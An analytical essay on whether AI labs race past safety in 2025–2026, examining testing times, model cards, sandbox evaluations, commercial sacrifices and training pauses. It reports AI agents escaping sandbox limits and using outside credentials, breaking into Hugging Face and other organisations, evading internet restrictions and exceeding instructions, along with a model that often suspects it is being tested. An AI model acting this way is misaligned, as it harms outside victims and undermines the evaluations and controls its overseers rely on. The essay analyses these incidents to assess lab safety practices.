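Epoch's median of seven weeks includes every time OpenAI replaced its own model, so it may understate how long a leading laboratory can wait before another company catches up. On Epoch's later scores, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 each stayed ahead of every other company's models for more than three months, while GPT-5.5 Pro did so for just under seven weeks. Leaders have therefore sometimes had time for several weeks of extra testing, though they could be sure of this only afterwards, and that time may be shrinking.

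### Days instead of months

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressured to finish the safety tests for GPT-4o in about a week, to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It didn't blame a rival, but observers could infer competition from the date, because OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI already led Epoch's index with GPT-4 Turbo, so it would have been harder for it to justify shorter testing by competition than for a laboratory that was behind.

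The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to run checks that had once taken months. Its unnamed sources attributed this to pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. The newspaper also reported a complaint that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model instead of the one it released.

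OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that the earlier versions were practically identical to the final ones. It said it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Here too, others, not the company, cited competition as the reason.

Shortly before OpenAI released its next model, o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on Epoch's index, so OpenAI had a better excuse for hurrying than it had the year before. It released o3 on 16 April and regained the lead. No other company clearly beat o3 until November, although xAI's Grok 4 roughly matched it in July. OpenAI could probably have tested o3 for another month and still released the leading model. Its staff couldn't have known that in April, but the episode suggests that a laboratory can easily overestimate how much a short delay will hurt its competitive position.

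Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the safety document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. It published a short one about three weeks later. Gemini had no card for nearly all of its time at the top of the index. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already done safety testing. Critics, including dozens of British parliamentarians who signed an open letter that August, accused it of breaking a transparency promise made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Google didn't cite competition, so attributing the delay to it is again an inference. A late card stops outsiders from checking the tests while people are already using the model, though it doesn't show that the testing was short.

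Anthropic took longer over Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model it released to everyone. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), the company said it had spent months improving the safeguards and that they were now robust enough. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks thought that part of the reason for the release was "competitive, plain and simple", because being first on the market with such a model matters. Both explanations could be true, since a company may wait until its safeguards are ready and then release the model as soon as it can.

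### When tests stop ruling things out

More time would have added little to Anthropic's automated tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model did so well on most of the tests of AI research ability that they could no longer show it was below the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to the system card, the safety report published with the model. None thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

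The employees' unanimous answer is somewhat reassuring, because people who work with a model every day know a lot about what it can't do. But they worked for the company that wanted to release it. Anthropic could have collected better evidence, though much more slowly, by giving Opus 4.6 real research jobs for several weeks and comparing it with new recruits. Mowshowitz concluded that the company was mostly deciding by whether its own arguments seemed reasonable, some time before its policy openly allowed this. Anthropic didn't mention rivals, and OpenAI's release of a model on the same day is only weak evidence that competition played a part.

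The problem returned in November 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested it before release. So Anthropic hadn't given up outside testing to save time, and the dispute was about what it concluded from the results.

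Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects that the company couldn't be confident of this after METR's report. A few days before he reviewed the system card, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He has a point, since the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress and METR's range includes two. However, METR's figure was for a newer internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in ability, and Anthropic's policy compares the pace with the company's own past, which may not be what METR measured.

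METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's testers had complained in 2025 about having to work with early versions. This time the early version was better at AI research than the released one, so testing it was more likely to overstate this danger than to understate it.

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for helping experts create new biological weapons. In the trials, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But he wanted to know what score would have changed the decision. A company that doesn't name that score in advance risks the "frog-boiling" effect that Chris Painter warned about, and a company in a hurry has an extra reason not to name it.

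### Whether faster testing is weaker

OpenAI's reply that it has become more efficient could well be right, because the number of days is a crude measure of how much testing was done. Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would defeat them across many requests. Twenty-five people working 40 hours a week could do 1,000 hours of testing in one week. Software can run far more tests at once, and OpenAI argued in April 2025 that automated tests would let it keep up with more frequent model updates, while experts examined the models in more depth as a check.

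Mythos 5.2 provides some evidence for this view. Anthropic put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible to complete without escaping. The share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox was:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
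| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A few experts testing by hand could hardly have covered so many situations, or repeated them so consistently for five models. The tests also weren't a formality, since they found plenty of bad behaviour in the earlier models.

But Help Net Security also reports that the new model said more often than any other recent Claude that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic admits that this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Some of the improvement from 21% to 3.1% could therefore come from the model recognising tests better, and running more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't show how much. Anthropic also monitors its models during training, reviews transcripts of their work inside the company and studies their internal workings. Those methods may help, though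 there are no transcripts of real work to review until people have used the model for a while.

In early testing, the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than those on Fable 5.1, and the company says the safeguards are just as robust. Anthropic may have loosened the filters because fewer blocks are good for business, or the filters may have become better at recognising harmless requests. The number of blocks isn't enough to tell which, because it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through.

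Automated tests work best on dangers that someone has already thought of. A fixed set of tests could miss capabilities like the ones in GPT-4 that took two months to find. A laboratory could check by running its quick tests and a months-long expert examination on the same model, then counting what the quick tests missed. If it used a model it had already released, the check wouldn't delay a release or give a rival any advantage. OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times didn't include such a comparison.

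## When laboratories accepted a cost

One clear commercial sacrifice would refute the strict form of the racing charge. Amodei claimed nine in his October 2026 reply to Calvin. Some, such as Anthropic's long safety reports and its support for state AI laws, mainly concern what the company told the public or asked of governments. Four others changed what it sold or whom it sold to, which makes them a harder test of the charge.

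### Four months without a general release

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release one to the public until 9 June. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company said a public release would be too dangerous because the models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered them only to a limited set of partners working on cyber defence, who could look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had an equally capable tool. The Next Web describes the model released in June, Claude Fable 5, as a version of Mythos with guardrails against high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

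OpenAI gained from the wait, since its GPT-5.5 Pro led Epoch's index for nearly seven weeks of it. Anthropic gave up several months of sales but kept its place at the frontier. Investors valued it above all its rivals in May, while the hold was still in place, and Fable 5 later went straight to the top of the major benchmarks.

Withholding Mythos from general release probably did some good. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A general release in February might have given attackers such a tool months before they could have got it elsewhere. Amodei says that many companies used the time to secure their systems. However, the restrictions failed to keep out members of a Discord group, who got into the preview version on the day Anthropic announced it.

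Anthropic also had business reasons to wait. A wave of break-ins using its product could have led to lawsuits and new laws, and calling a product too dangerous to sell is good advertising. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls that OpenAI said much the same about its model GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei led the research team that built it. But a few weeks' delay would have produced most of the publicity, so Anthropic's four-month wait is strong evidence against the strict charge.

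### Biologists and Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic's biological safeguards lose it customers partly because harmless biology questions far outnumber dangerous ones. In an invented example, 10 in every million biology questions come from people planning an attack. A filter that catches all ten but blocks 1% of the rest would reject about 10,000 harmless questions. Loosening it would please most of the people who asked them, but might let one of the ten through.

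Amodei wrote that Anthropic wants "zero tolerance" for the threat of bioweapons, because tests of how much its models could help an attacker gave worrying results and the company had blocked possible attempts to use Claude for such weapons. After months of work, the filters still raised false alarms. He called this "very painful" because he especially wants biomedical researchers as customers, but said the company would keep the safeguards. Meanwhile, rivals gain because they can offer biologists a more permissive model.

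Anthropic's own scaling policy requires these protections, but the company chose to keep them unconditional when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It could have made them depend on what rivals do, as it did with its promise to pause. Self-interest may have contributed, because an attack traced to Claude could ruin the company, but every laboratory faces that danger and some evidently accept looser filters.

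Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies controlled by the People's Republic of China, including those that operate through third countries. Amodei believes it was the first frontier company to do this and is still the only one. He says Anthropic has given up significant short-term business as a result, though he gives no figure. Chinese developers and any competitors that still accept these customers can gain from the refusal. Freedom Bunker reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November.

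The refusal might protect Anthropic from distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Amodei says distillation is generally not a major commercial threat to his company, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. A better objection is that the refusal is about which countries lead in AI. A laboratory that believes democracies have to win can turn away Chinese money out of conviction and still race as fast as it can. The lost revenue is evidence against the claim that Anthropic only wants money, but it is little evidence of whether the company would slow down.

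### The dispute with the Department of War

In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, and Claude became the first frontier model authorised to run on the government's classified networks. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic barred the military from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or building it into fully autonomous weapons.

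The company kept these limits in February 2026, when the department wanted them removed. Amodei later wrote that this public stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future", which is a claim about risk rather than money lost. The company was risking more than the contract, because a hostile government can also scare away other customers.

The refusal could do little to keep AI out of the disputed uses, because any competitor willing to accept the department's terms could offer to take over the work, much as another chemist could take the job that Glover's weapons scientist turned down. Anthropic could still control whether its own model took part and whether the dispute made other people at the laboratories think about the same limits. The letters of support from OpenAI employees suggest that the dispute did prompt others to think about them.

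Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after Anthropic's refusal, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on that benefit, and a sacrifice should be judged by what the company could expect at the time. Few executives would start a dispute with their own government to gain app downloads. Of the four cases, this one is the hardest to explain as ordinary business.

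### Pauses after the summer's incidents

The strict charge covers speed as well as sales. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training, mostly after a model had done something its developer hadn't authorised.

| Announced | Laboratory | What it held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Its agents broke into Hugging Face |
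| About 1 September | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents that became public in late July |
| Late September | OpenAI | Other training and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it trusts its new safeguards | An agent got round internet restrictions |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Unauthorised behaviour by the model |
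| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*, and the Press Trust of India reported the late-September one. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause. KTVU reports that Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

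Anthropic gave up more than computing time during its summer pause. It stopped developing new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. But Axios also observes that neither company was stopping altogether, and because their pauses came close together, neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have by pausing alone.

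A pause after an incident is weaker evidence of restraint than one made without pressure. A laboratory whose agents have attacked outsiders has to answer to the victims, politicians and its own staff, and it may not know how to continue safely. Still, the pauses show that laboratories sometimes stop even when their rivals are making progress.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive, because the company gave up a model it had planned to release in October. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. But by November OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's best public model on one index, so it could still compete. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Mythos, by contrast, was dangerous to outsiders because it did a difficult job well. Customers would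 have been happy to buy it, so holding it back is better evidence that Anthropic will put safety ahead of sales.

### What the pacing essays promised

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

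Anthropic committed to only one of the three steps in Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators, which required a much smaller sacrifice than a delay. The other two depended on cooperation from rival companies and foreign governments. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that no company would have to give up its commercial advantage if companies slowed down together. The plan was therefore designed to spare Anthropic the kind of sacrifice that would test the accusation that it is racing.

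Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," according to Freedom Bunker. That is consistent with the essay, which had ruled out little.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from 30 November, went further. Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei said the extra time was mainly for protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from the teams that make the models more capable to safety and security work. Mathur reports that more than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. The company had also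 fixed over 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Press accounts disagree about whether Anthropic also stopped releasing models. Scripps News, which carried a CNN report, says the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, says the same and adds that the company limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. But Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the company delayed the release of only some models, until it could detect misuse better, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also refers to "some model launches".

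The narrower version fits the dates better. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, and kept selling all its existing models. It was probably holding back particular unreleased models. Amodei called the resulting delays costly, but outsiders can't estimate the cost without knowing how good the withheld models are.

### How much six weeks costs

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial in a race" as close as the one among the leading American companies, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. He said those companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of the Chinese ones. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that he conceded in a footnote that Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale research, which would recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

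If a laboratory leads by a few months, a delay of six weeks uses up a large share of its lead. The last column below assumes, purely for illustration, that the smaller research recovers two of the six weeks:

| Lead over the nearest rival | Share of the lead lost | Share lost if research recovers two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 69% | 46% |
| 3 months | 46% | 31% |
| 4 months | 35% | 23% |

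The argument that short delays do little harm seems wrong here, provided that Anthropic had in fact planned to start in November and that its rivals don't slow down too. The delay may even set Anthropic back further than it would have a year earlier. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so a six-week delay would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay at the old pace.

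The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Its researchers can still use the previous model, so the wait only denies them the new model's improvements. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, and that the essay doesn't say anyone will check.

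Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 just 48 days apart. If it finished training significantly better models at the same rate, each model would be out of date before a 60-day rule allowed it to help with capability research, whereas under a 14-day rule it could help for most of the interval.

### Whether the delay was a choice

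Critics on X accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as restraint. Nobody outside the company saw the original plan, as Tech Trenches points out, or will see when training starts. But there is some evidence that the delay was deliberate. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights better. Even Tech Trenches accepts that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Moving more than 100 people away from capability work would also be a strange choice for a company trying to catch up with a missed schedule.

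Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors saw no cost, because they had known about a delay for a month from the prospectus. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. We can't infer from the share price how much the delay will cost Anthropic in sales.

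The delay is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's decision nine months earlier to drop its broad duty to pause. Anthropic had argued then that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In November it delayed alone, despite having close rivals, because it wanted better security and alignment before training its next model. The old promise was about shortcomings of this kind, and the new policy probably didn't require a delay in that situation.

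This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can show restraint without a rigid rule. It also weakens the argument that competition made the old promise unworkable, because Anthropic found that it could wait at least six weeks. Its defenders can fairly answer that a short delay is very different from one that might last for years, as Karnofsky feared the old security requirements would cause. But the old promise tied the restart to a standard that others could read, whereas this delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied. The delay would be much better evidence of restraint if Anthropic published the criteria for January and let its embedded evaluators confirm that it had met them.

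Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in thezvi about Amodei's promise to stop altogether if he ever came to believe that AI can't be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if that becomes true, or why he would then stop. A six-week delay doesn't resolve this, because Amodei still considers pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

### When restraint pays

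Concern for reputation could partly explain every case in this section. Tech Trenches compares the dates of Anthropic's warnings with those of its product launches and share sales and finds that they repeatedly fall close together, though it admits that it can't prove anyone timed them. The pattern proves little, because Anthropic raised money in February and May, filed for its flotation in June, listed in November and released models throughout the autumn, so a warning on almost any date in 2026 would have been near a launch or a share sale. A cynic could have read the November essay as an advertisement if it came before the flotation, or as bad news kept quiet until the shares were sold if it came after, although the prospectus had mentioned the delay.

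The race to the top is supposed to make restraint benefit the laboratories that practice it. The better it works, the less each decision shows about what Anthropic would do without that benefit. Mowshowitz also suspects that some of the decisions on Amodei's list were forced in ways the public can't see.

This criticism has limits, because a company can expect some benefit from a good decision and still take a real risk. Anthropic didn't know in February that the public would side with it against the Department of War, or that it would be in the lead again when it finally released a Mythos-class model. The strict version of the criticism would be right only if every one of these decisions had been almost certain to benefit the company that made it.

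Rivals have copied the less demanding measures more readily than the more demanding ones. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Sam Altman endorsed embedded evaluators soon after Amodei proposed them. By Mowshowitz's account, though, both laboratories have held back some of the promised access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman published their proposal for limits on superintelligence a few hours after Amodei announced the training delay. The proposal contained no timeline, and OpenAI didn't match the six-week delay.
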